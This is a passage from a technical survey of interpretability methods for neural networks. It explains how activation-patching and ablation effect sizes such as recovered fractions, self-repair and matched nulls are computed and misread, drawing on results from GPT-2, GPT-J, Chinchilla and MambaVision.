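The numerator and denominator of the recovered fraction come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect travels by a particular route. A drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. Its total effect is the whole difference it makes to the risk of stroke. Its indirect effect through blood pressure is the difference made by giving untreated patients the blood pressure they would have had on the drug, while changing nothing else. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, traces these measures to Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001). Vig and colleagues (2020) popularised them for language models by using them to score individual neurons and attention heads.

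In a patching experiment, the total effect of changing the prompt is the clean score minus the corrupted score, and the indirect effect through one component is the patched score minus the corrupted score. The recovered fraction is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

The fractions for different components don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be read as each component's share of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that produces the right answer only if both A and B are working. Restoring either one alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so A and B both score 0 even though both are essential. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, so both score 1.

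Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, reverses these results. Corrupting A or B alone breaks the behaviour if C needs both, but does nothing if either one is enough. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary, so a recovered fraction is hard to interpret unless the paper states the direction of patching.

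A component's measured effect also depends on its position in the network. In another of their examples, the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean activation fully recovers the prediction, since that activation already reflects what the head did. If only the head is restored and "Peace" is still corrupted, none of the prediction is recovered.

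In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) gave four language models short Python functions in which a comment or a name sometimes contradicted the code, and patched the residual stream at one token and layer at a time. Taking the best layer in each run, median recovery was 1.01 at the words that differed between the prompts, 1.00 at the final token, and 0.52 at influential tokens in between. The first two figures are almost guaranteed. If the prompts differ only in a few words, copying the activations of those words at the start of the network reproduces the other run, and copying the final token's activation at the end of the network reproduces its answer. The 0.52 is more informative, although it covers only tokens that had already passed a cut-off of 0.3.

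### When the denominator is small

Now suppose the clean score is 0.06, the corrupted score is −0.04 and the patched score is 0.01. The recovered fraction is 0.05/0.10, again 0.5. With only two possible answers, the patch in the first example raised the probability of Paris from 18% to 73%, whereas this patch raises it from 49.0% to 50.2%. The model barely distinguished the clean and corrupted prompts, so there was almost no behaviour to recover. A reader can tell the two cases apart only if the paper also reports the raw scores.

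The fraction "typically lies in [0,1]" (Zhang and Nanda), and it can also fall outside this range. It exceeds 1 when the patched run scores higher than the clean run. This can happen if another component normally lowers the score for the right answer and the researcher has restored only the component that raises it. With the scores from the first example, a patched score of 4.0 would give 1.1. The fraction is negative when restoring a component lowers the score for the right answer. In the same example, a patched score of −2.0 would give −0.1. Values outside the range can be genuine findings about the network.

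Other extreme values occur when the denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, is close to zero. When the gap is 0.10, a patch that adds 0.30 logits has a recovered fraction of 3. An error of 0.05 in the patched score changes the fraction by 0.5, compared with 0.01 when the gap is 5. If the model favours Paris slightly more on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, the denominator is negative and a helpful component appears harmful.

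A few prompts with small gaps can dominate the average fraction recovered. Suppose a patch adds 0.5 logits on each of ten prompts. On nine of them the gap is 5, so the fraction recovered is 0.1. On the tenth the gap is 0.05, so the fraction is 10. The mean of the ten fractions is 1.09, which looks like complete recovery. Dividing the average change by the average gap instead gives 0.11.

Clipping, which replaces every fraction above 1 with 1 and every fraction below 0 with 0, only partly corrects the mean. In this example it lowers the mean to 0.19, still well above 0.11. Clipping also introduces a bias. If a component has no real effect but its measured fractions are 0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, the true mean is 0 but the clipped mean is 0.1. Clipping also hides any component that works against the right answer, because its negative fractions become 0.

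Leaving out prompts with a very small gap is safer, provided the paper reports how many it left out. Abdelsalam and colleagues warn that normalised recovery can look large when the raw change is modest. They repeated their analysis using only pairs of prompts whose scores differed by at least 0.10 logits, and also tried minimums of 0.05 and 0.25. Even 0.10 is lenient, because the second example above would pass. Researchers would do better to choose the minimum as they would a smallest effect of interest, by asking how big a difference between the two prompts would be worth explaining.

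### Logits, probabilities and text

The judgment also depends on the units used to measure the effect. Adding one logit to an answer multiplies its odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting value. In a two-way choice, this raises the answer's probability from 50% to 73% if the logit difference starts at 0, but only from 99.3% to 99.8% if it starts at 5. The two effects are equal in logits, but the first is about 55 times as large in probability.

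The same change can look large in relative terms and small in absolute terms, a problem doctors also face when they report risk. When the logit difference rises from 5 to 6, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 0.67% to 0.25%, which is a relative reduction of 63% and an absolute reduction of 0.4 percentage points.

Dividing by the gap doesn't remove the disagreement. In the first example, the patch recovered half of the logit gap. The probabilities are 97.1% for the clean run, 18.2% for the corrupted run and 73.1% for the patched run, so the same patch recovered 70% of the probability gap.

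Zhang and Nanda compared logit difference and probability on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, and it includes two heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping names, they detected both of these heads using logit difference but only one using probability. Probability is a poor measure of harmful components when the right answer is already unlikely in the corrupted run. For example, lowering the logit difference from −5 to −6 reduces the right answer's probability by only 0.4 percentage points.

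They recommend the logit difference for this reason among others, and it suits the study of internal parts because these add their contributions to a running total. But it covers only two tokens, so a patch that raises the scores of Paris and Rome equally has no measured effect. It can also change considerably, as in the change from 5 to 6, without any change in the model's answer.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) measured effects on both next-token probabilities and the text the model writes, which is all that most users see. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The models often followed the expert, and Eftekharizadeh then asked them to explain their answer. To test whether the explanation drew on the expert's opinion, Eftekharizadeh edited a direction in the model's activations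 that encoded which option the expert had named. Some edits erased this information, and others patched in its value from a prompt where the expert named a different wrong option.

The first measure was the shift in the model's next-token probabilities just before the explanation began, scaled so that changing the expert's opinion in the prompt gives a shift of 1. The largest effect in the three main models was 0.0028 (confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), from erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B. This was clearly above zero but only 0.28% of the shift from changing the prompt.

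The second measure was the text of the explanation, up to 48 tokens long. The effect on the text was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons for Qwen3-1.7B, 2,975 of 2,988 for Qwen3-8B and 1,987 of 2,010 for Llama-3.2-3B. The models always chose the most probable next token, so an edit could change the text only by making a different token the most probable.

Eftekharizadeh cautions that these zeros don't prove the edits had no effect, because the measure can miss a small one. If the models had drawn each token at random according to its probability, small shifts would occasionally have changed the text. The measure can also overstate an effect, because when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can swap them and change the rest of the explanation. The size of an effect on text therefore depends on how close the competing tokens were as well as on what the researcher did to the network,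 so a claim about what users will read needs both measurements.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known effect sizes from patching. The study aimed to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Its method, causal tracing, corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the model's initial representation of the subject, here "The Space Needle". The researcher then restores activations from a run without the noise and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

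Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. At the same token, restoring the outputs of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) recovered up to 6.6 points (35%), and restoring attention recovered 1.6 points (9%). These effects overlap because MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

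Later work showed how much such figures depend on the procedure. Zhang and Nanda repeated the perceptron experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, comparing the effects of corrupting the subject with random noise and swapping it for another subject. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise, and the clear peak that noise produced around layer 16 barely stood out when they swapped subjects. They also found that restoring several adjacent layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done, gave a more pronounced peak than patching each layer separately and adding up the effects.

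Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's internal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any it normally receives. In the name-completion task, noise made one head appear to hurt performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps. They do not say that noise inflates the results, and on some arithmetic problems swapping tokens produced a sharper peak than adding noise. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still complete the prompt correctly, so there is little or no lost performance for patching to recover.

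### Tracing and editing

Meng and colleagues also built ROME, an editing method that changes a fact by altering the weights of one perceptron layer. After an edit, the model might place the Space Needle in Paris. They used their tracing results to choose the layer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger tracing effects predict more successful edits, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact and each of nine layers, they calculated the recovered fraction on the probability scale. They then edited that layer with ROME and measured how much the probability of the new, false answer rose, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the two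 measures was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well for facts with larger tracing effects. In most layers the correlation was close to zero.

They also asked how much of the variance in editing success each factor explained across all the layers:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points of explained variance. But this test may have been too easy for ROME. Its average success was above 96% in every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict.

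The follow-up experiments are harder to dismiss. Hase and colleagues tried three more editing methods and four more editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing effects never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They added the most, about 3 points (p < 0.0001), when the edit had to work on a noisy prompt like those used in tracing.

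That effect is highly significant but not much use. Variance explained makes effects look smaller than they are, as in Funder and Ozer's coin game. The square root of 0.032 is about 0.18, close to the average correlation in social psychology. But someone choosing where to edit would do better to ignore the tracing results and always pick an early or middle layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed outside the layers tracing identifies because information builds up over many layers, and a change in one layer can override what the others contributed. Their results mean that a large patching effect is poor evidence about where to intervene to change the model's behaviour, though they don't conclude that tracing is wrong about where the model carries a fact. They tested only two models on short factual prompts, and the results might not hold for other kinds of knowledge.

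### Whether an effect survives a change upstream

A circuit explanation combines effects that researchers usually measured one component at a time. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, researchers may assume that the head would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one head at a time generally can't test this assumption. Patching the later head leaves the earlier one in its clean state, and patching the earlier head makes the later one recompute its output. Neither patch measures the effect of changing the earlier head while setting the later head's output to a chosen value.

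Their solution, which they call the four-point transport contrast, is to set both outputs directly. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the earlier head has output u and the later head has output v, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. Then

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the later head's effect after the earlier head has changed, and the second is its effect when the earlier head is clean. Suppose that when the earlier head is clean, replacing the later head's output lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.5, an effect of −0.5. Suppose also that changing only the earlier head lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.0. If replacing the later head's output then lowers it to 1.5, the effect is still −0.5 and T is 0. If the replacement lowers it only to 1.9, the effect is −0.1 and T is 0.4.

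Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. In that circuit, Name Mover heads copy the right name to the output, and earlier S-Inhibition heads make them pay less attention to the repeated name. They tested every pairing of four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers on three prompts. Of these 36 cases, 31 ran successfully and had output that varied enough to analyse. For each case, they measured T at 256 combinations of head outputs. They replaced each head's whole output because patching only part of it can act through normally dormant pathways.

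In the median run, the root mean square of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect of about a third of a logit. T could be larger for individual combinations, and the largest T in a run was typically 17.4% of the typical effect.

The denominator matters here too. Kadu and colleagues also divided T by the full range of the Name Mover's effect over all the outputs they tried, including exaggerated ones beyond the values from any real prompt. By that measure, the median was only 0.43%.

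They had chosen this analysis after seeing the data, so they registered a replication before collecting more. It used the same heads and 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. They set two criteria, each of which had to hold in at least seven templates. The median size of T had to be below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. Both criteria held in all eight templates, with medians between 0.52% and 0.88% of the range. The first was easy to meet, since 0.10 logits is more than ten times the size they had originally found. The second was stricter, but the full range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so 1% of the range is roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

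The replication also included a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task. The comparison was inconclusive because most of the contrasts for those heads were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding errors. The registered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still describe the overall result as exploratory.

Kadu and colleagues could not predict T from ordinary patching data using a cubic formula fitted to the single-head results. On combinations not used in the fit, the formula's typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always guessing zero. Measuring T directly took two additional runs for each combination.

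The test shows that the two heads' effects on the answer nearly add up when the researchers fix the Name Mover's output themselves. It doesn't show that the heads act independently, because in normal operation an S-Inhibition head influences the answer by changing what the Name Mover attends to and therefore what it writes. Ordinary patching of the S-Inhibition head alone also changes the Name Mover's output, so patching each head separately and adding the two results could still give a badly wrong estimate of their combined effect.

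## Measuring effects by ablation

Patching measures what a component contributes to the difference between two prompts. Researchers use ablation more broadly, to measure how much worse the model does without the component. Later layers will read some value from every component, so the researcher has to replace the activation she removes, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement she chooses. It also depends on how later components respond, and part of it may be damage that any equally large disturbance would have caused.

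### What goes in the component's place

The three usual methods are zero ablation, which replaces an activation with zero; mean ablation, which uses an average; and resample ablation, which uses the activation on a random other input. Counterfactual ablation takes the activation from an input that differs from the original only in the detail of interest, such as the same sentence with different names, so it is a form of patching. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) added optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average. They search for that constant by gradient descent.

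Suppose a component's activation is a single number that adds directly to the logit difference, and that it equals 4, 5, 5 and 6 on four prompts. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 5 on average, but most of that drop is the same on every prompt and carries no information about which prompt the model was given. Mean ablation replaces the activation with 5, which changes the logit difference by at most 1. Resample ablation typically changes it about 1.4 times as much as mean ablation does, because the difference between two random draws has twice the variance of a single draw. If the activation were 5 on every prompt, mean and resample ablation would have no effect, while zero ablation would still lower the logit difference by 5.

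Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input that later components needed, and spoofing gives them false information. For example, a resampled activation might indicate that the sentence is about Susan when the rest of the network indicates Mary, a combination that did not occur in training. They argue that only deletion reflects the component's importance. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete all the information the component carried about the input, so any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing.

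They compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks, using the name-completion task from the previous section. Damage here means how much the ablated model's predictions differ from the intact model's. The table gives figures for the median component.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of damage from this method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
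|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation uses the least damaging constant, so it can't do more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. For the median component, the measured damage is nine times as high under zero ablation as under optimal ablation, and three times as high under mean ablation. The methods also rank components differently, so a researcher can't convert one method's results into another's by multiplying by a fixed factor.

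The case for optimal ablation depends on defining a component's importance by the best the model could do without that component's information. Li and Janson concede that the method doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because every possible constant may pass some information to later layers.

Mean ablation also requires a choice of inputs to average over. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) ablated each of 604 classes of connection in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Replacing a signal with its average on the same stimulus leaked information about that stimulus, so Dhawan took the average from other stimuli. A fast approximation of each connection's effect had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects when calculated for that replacement, but only 0.13 when calculated for zero ablation.

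### Why patching and ablation disagree

In the simplest case, one formula covers all these methods. If a component has level a on the current prompt and affects the output with weight w, replacing a with a new value v changes the output by

w × (v − a).

In patching, v is the component's level on another prompt. In zero ablation, v is 0. This gives, as formulas, the two results already mentioned from *A Theory of Conditional Collapse*:

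patching effect = w × (level on the other prompt − level on this prompt)

ablation effect = −w × (level on this prompt).

If the weight is 1 and the level is 5.0 on the other prompt and 4.5 on this one, patching changes the output by 0.5. Ablation changes it by −4.5, which is nine times as large and in the opposite direction.

The two methods can also give conflicting results about whether a component matters at all. The same paper proves this with an example that works for two or more components. Suppose there are three, each with a weight of 1 and a level of −0.5 on the current prompt and 1 on the other. The model's score on the current prompt is −1, and it changes its answer if the score rises above zero. Patching any one component adds 1.5, which brings the score to 0.5 and flips the answer, so each component is sufficient to change the answer. Ablating any one adds 0.5, which leaves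 the score at −0.5 and the answer unchanged, so no single component is necessary for keeping it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every replacement value on a single scale, which they call the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the component at its own level, −1 gives it the level from a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 puts it halfway between. If m is the midpoint of the two levels and Δ is the other prompt's level minus this one's, the dose of a replacement v is

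λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

For levels of 4.5 and 5.0, m is 4.75 and Δ is 0.5, so zero ablation has a dose of 2 × 4.75/0.5 = 19. It exaggerates the distinction between the two prompts nineteenfold instead of removing it. As with the recovered fraction, the problem is a small denominator. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation was roughly neutral on average but still gave large doses to pairs of prompts with little contrast.

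### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation can make an important component look dispensable even when the replacement is well chosen. If either of two heads can supply the right name, as with components A and B in the earlier patching example, performance doesn't change until both are removed, and then the model fails completely. A researcher who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither does anything.

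In that example, the second head does the same thing whether or not the first is there. In language models, however, later components often partly restore the answer after an ablation by changing their output, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one form of this the Hydra effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, they resampled the output of one layer at a time in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts.

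They compared two numbers for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer writes towards the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that answer's logit when later layers can respond to the ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After an ablation, a later attention layer often wrote more strongly towards the answer, while late perceptron layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less.

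In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributed 1 logit directly would therefore appear to contribute about 0.3. The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and ablated networks. Dropout, a training technique that switches parts of a network off at random, can teach models to cope with missing parts, but McGrath and colleagues ruled out this explanation because Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout.

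The 70% figure doesn't generalise. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model predicted the right token more strongly after the ablation than before.

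Part of this came from layer normalisation, in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing positively to it.

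They estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but call this figure directional rather than precise. They clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, which can bias the average upwards, as it did for recovered fractions.

Erasure can also look like self-repair. If a head adds 1 logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Under Rushing and Nanda's formula, the other 0.7 counts as self-repair, though no component has taken over the head's function. They found that small sets of neurons, which varied by prompt, did much of this erasing.

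Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find circuits by ablation, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will stand out even if their measured effects shrink. Ablation is less reliable for components near the cut-off, particularly if the model compensates for the loss of some more than others.

### Backups and counterweights

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured hidden redundancy in the name-completion circuit. Ablating its three main Name Mover heads together lowers the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of only 11%. Eight backup heads replace much of the main heads' lost contribution, and their own direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

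A fully dormant backup head has no effect on the intact model, so no single-head test of that model can distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, with and without the main heads in place, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. This ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

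They also checked whether removing any three heads would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three, they kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in damage to task performance and in how far they shifted the model's output. With these sets removed, backups outranked other heads about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The result therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much their removal damaged performance.

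The method works less well elsewhere. In 11 of 12 further tests covering four kinds of circuit, growth was positively related to how much repair a head carried out. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20), leaving most of the variation in repair unexplained.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "backup" components respond gradually to changes in other components, rather than switching on when another fails. They gave four language models statements to judge true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then gradually varied the dose to these core neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions. Of the 81, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, whereas the contribution of a component that switches on should stay flat until some threshold and then rise.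 Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses to within 9% of each direction's range, in the median case.

Most of the 68 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, whose support for the right verdict falls as the core signal gets stronger. Many oppose that verdict in the intact model, like the erasing neurons above. Weakening the core signal reduces their opposition, which looks like repair in an ablation study. The same rule held for seven of the ten heads they could test in the name-completion circuit, and all seven were counterweights.

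Gong and colleagues' data are compatible with this account. Their backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and the contribution grew step by step as they removed more of the main heads. But Ahmad and colleagues restricted their main study to components that visibly write words related to truth or falsity, and they tested only one true-or-false task at a single token, so other tasks may contain real switches.

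The two groups also find a smaller role for normalisation than Rushing and Nanda's 30% might suggest. In Ahmad and colleagues' audit, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in later components, and the backups Gong and colleagues studied kept about 80% of their growth when it was frozen. These results don't directly conflict with the 30% figure, because the percentages have different denominators and replacing a signal with one from another prompt doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

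Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition between neighbouring layers in normal operation. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between the two is about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed the output, the next layer could write in the missing direction, which looks like repair. This can't explain every case of self-repair, because the pattern is absent from GPT-2, whose backup heads are the best-known example.

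### Matched nulls in MambaVision

Self-repair makes ablation effects too small, but they can also be too large, because replacing an activation disturbs the network regardless of what the activation contained. *Size-Matched Nulls* (2026) separates the damage from this disturbance from the damage of losing the component's content. It compares each ablation with a matched null, a disturbance of the same size in the same place but without the component's content.

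The study tested three sizes of MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan an image patch by patch while updating a running summary. The researchers measured accuracy on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. For each block, they first replaced its output with its average output, which is called mean ablation. This is equivalent to adding the average output minus the actual output to the residual stream.

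The shuffled null adds the same numbers as the ablation in a different order. If the ablation adds (3, −1, 0, 2), the null might add (−1, 2, 3, 0), which has the same length but points in an unrelated direction. The researchers averaged over ten shuffles per block. A second null flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, for example to (−3, −1, 0, −2). This keeps large values in their original positions, but it is a weaker control because about half the entries stay unchanged. The content effect is the accuracy lost to the real ablation minus the accuracy lost to the null.

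In the smallest model, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled nulls lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, which lies entirely within the study's equivalence margin of ±0.10 points. The sign-flipped null gave nearly the same result, and the results for the two larger models were also within the margin.

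The researchers set the 0.10-point margin after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the runs with ten. They justify it by noting that different shuffles of the same block typically varied by more than this, with a median range of 0.17 points, and that the margin is 30% of the average damage from ablating a block. Both reasons concern the measurement rather than how large a difference in accuracy would matter in practice. The margin is also larger than the effect of ablating the least damaging block.

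To check that the test could detect a content effect, the study ran the same procedure on two image classifiers without Mamba blocks. Real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their nulls in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. The largest effects in the table below exceed these figures because some nulls did more damage than the real ablation.

| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Largest content effect, either direction (points) | Content share |
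|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

The last column matters because a block whose ablation does only 0.1 points of damage can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. The content share is the root-mean-square content effect divided by the root-mean-square damage, corrected for noise. By that measure, MambaVision is similar to Swin-T, and only DeiT-Small differs clearly. The content effects look negligible in points but moderate as a share of the damage, much as a risk can look small in absolute terms and larger in relative terms.

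The pooled average can also hide effects, because positive and negative ones cancel. Swin-T's average content effect is only 0.07 points, and its interval barely extends past the margin, although eight of the model's 12 blocks have significant effects individually. Using a single shuffle can also be misleading. Swin-T's first block appeared to have a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle, but 0.32 with ten.

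Ablating one attention block in MambaVision-T lowers performance by 1.13 points, the largest drop for any block in the model. Shuffled nulls in the same place lower it by 1.29 points, and sign-flipped nulls by 1.35. The block sits at a fragile position and receives the largest disturbance of any block, so we can't infer from its rank what it computes. A conventional analysis would mistakenly call it the most important block because of its effect size alone.

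Removing whole groups of blocks did more damage than the single ablations added together. Ablating the six attention blocks one at a time caused a total loss of 3.0 points, while ablating them together caused a loss of 20.6. Across the three models, ablating all the blocks of one type caused 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single losses. Disturbances that point the same way add up, which could explain the extra damage. To test this, the researchers built group nulls that applied the same shuffle to every block in a stage of the network, preserving any alignment between the blocks. These nulls caused only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their single losses, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks had computed. For neighbouring pairs, however, aligned nulls reproduced most of the extra damage.

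The pattern recurred when the researchers froze one mechanism instead of removing blocks. Mamba blocks use the input to adjust how they update their running summary. Freezing this adjustment in one block of MambaVision-T lowered performance by at most 0.23 points, but freezing it in all six lowered it by 1.14. The part that depended on the particular image accounted for 20% of the Mamba blocks' contribution, and for 28% and 32% in the larger models. The researchers checked the procedure on a Mamba language model, where it completely stopped the model from copying repeated sequences, a task that requires the adjustment.

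The real ablations and their nulls had nearly equivalent effects on accuracy and on how highly the model ranked the correct class, but they shifted the model's confidence by different amounts. On images with added noise, ablating some early Mamba blocks caused losses up to 4.1 points larger than their nulls did. On larger images, the pooled content effect was 0.23 points when the researchers recalculated the reference averages at the new size, but it vanished when they reused the old ones.

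### From vision models to language models

The reasoning behind matched nulls applies to any network whose components add to a residual stream, including language models. Shuffling an ablation is just as easy there and takes one extra run per shuffle. The 1.9-fold excess that Gong and colleagues measured in language models parallels the finding that single ablations understate what a group does. Their comparison with other sets of three heads addresses a similar concern, but it matched the sets on damage and shift in output, not on the size of the disturbance inside the network.

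The numbers don't transfer to language models, so they don't show that ablation effects there depend mostly on position, especially since DeiT-Small, the model closest in design (a plain stack of attention and perceptron layers), has a content share of 0.91. Even within MambaVision, the study can't separate the effect of block type from that of position, because Mamba blocks always come before attention blocks in each stage.

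Compensation may also work differently. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which the layers of vision transformers tended to reinforce one another, whereas neighbouring layers in most of their language models partly cancel each other. The outcome measure is different too, and there is no obvious way to convert an equivalence margin of 0.10 accuracy points into logits.

The shuffled null may need adapting for networks in which a few channels have much larger values than the rest, because shuffling can move those values into channels whose values are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, performance fell 10.1 points under the shuffled null and only 1.4 under the real ablation. A language-model researcher who saw such a result could not conclude that the layer's content was unimportant, and would need the sign-flipped null to find out how much of the damage came from the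 shuffling.

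## How much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for

The experiments so far each measured one component or a small group. A finished explanation names many components, and researchers usually report how much of the behaviour they produce together as a percentage. If the explanation is a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour is left. If it is a learned dictionary of features, they replace a layer with the dictionary's approximation of it and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Either percentage is easy to misread because it depends on what the researcher counted as 0%.

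### The indirect object circuit

The standard example of a circuit is the one for indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the previous two sections. GPT-2 small usually picks the right name, and did so on 79.7% of prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Four have already come up: the Name Movers, their backups, the S-Inhibition heads and the pair that makes the right name less likely. The other three supply the S-Inhibition heads with information about which name is repeated. Duplicate token heads detect the repetition directly, while previous token heads and induction heads provide the same information indirectly.

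To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts of the same form that contained random names. The average logit difference between the right and wrong names was then 87% of the full model's. If the full model favoured the right name by 3.0 logits, the circuit alone would favour it by about 2.6. In a choice between only those two names, the probability of the right one would fall from 95% to 93%.

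The 87% applies only to the choice between two names, given that the model will produce one. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the ablated heads with averages from sentences that all call for a name at the end, so those heads could still pass on the information that a name was due. The perceptron layers also kept running, because only attention heads were candidates for ablation. The 26 heads ran with their own weights, so the test would have given 87% even if Wang and colleagues had misdescribed what each head does.

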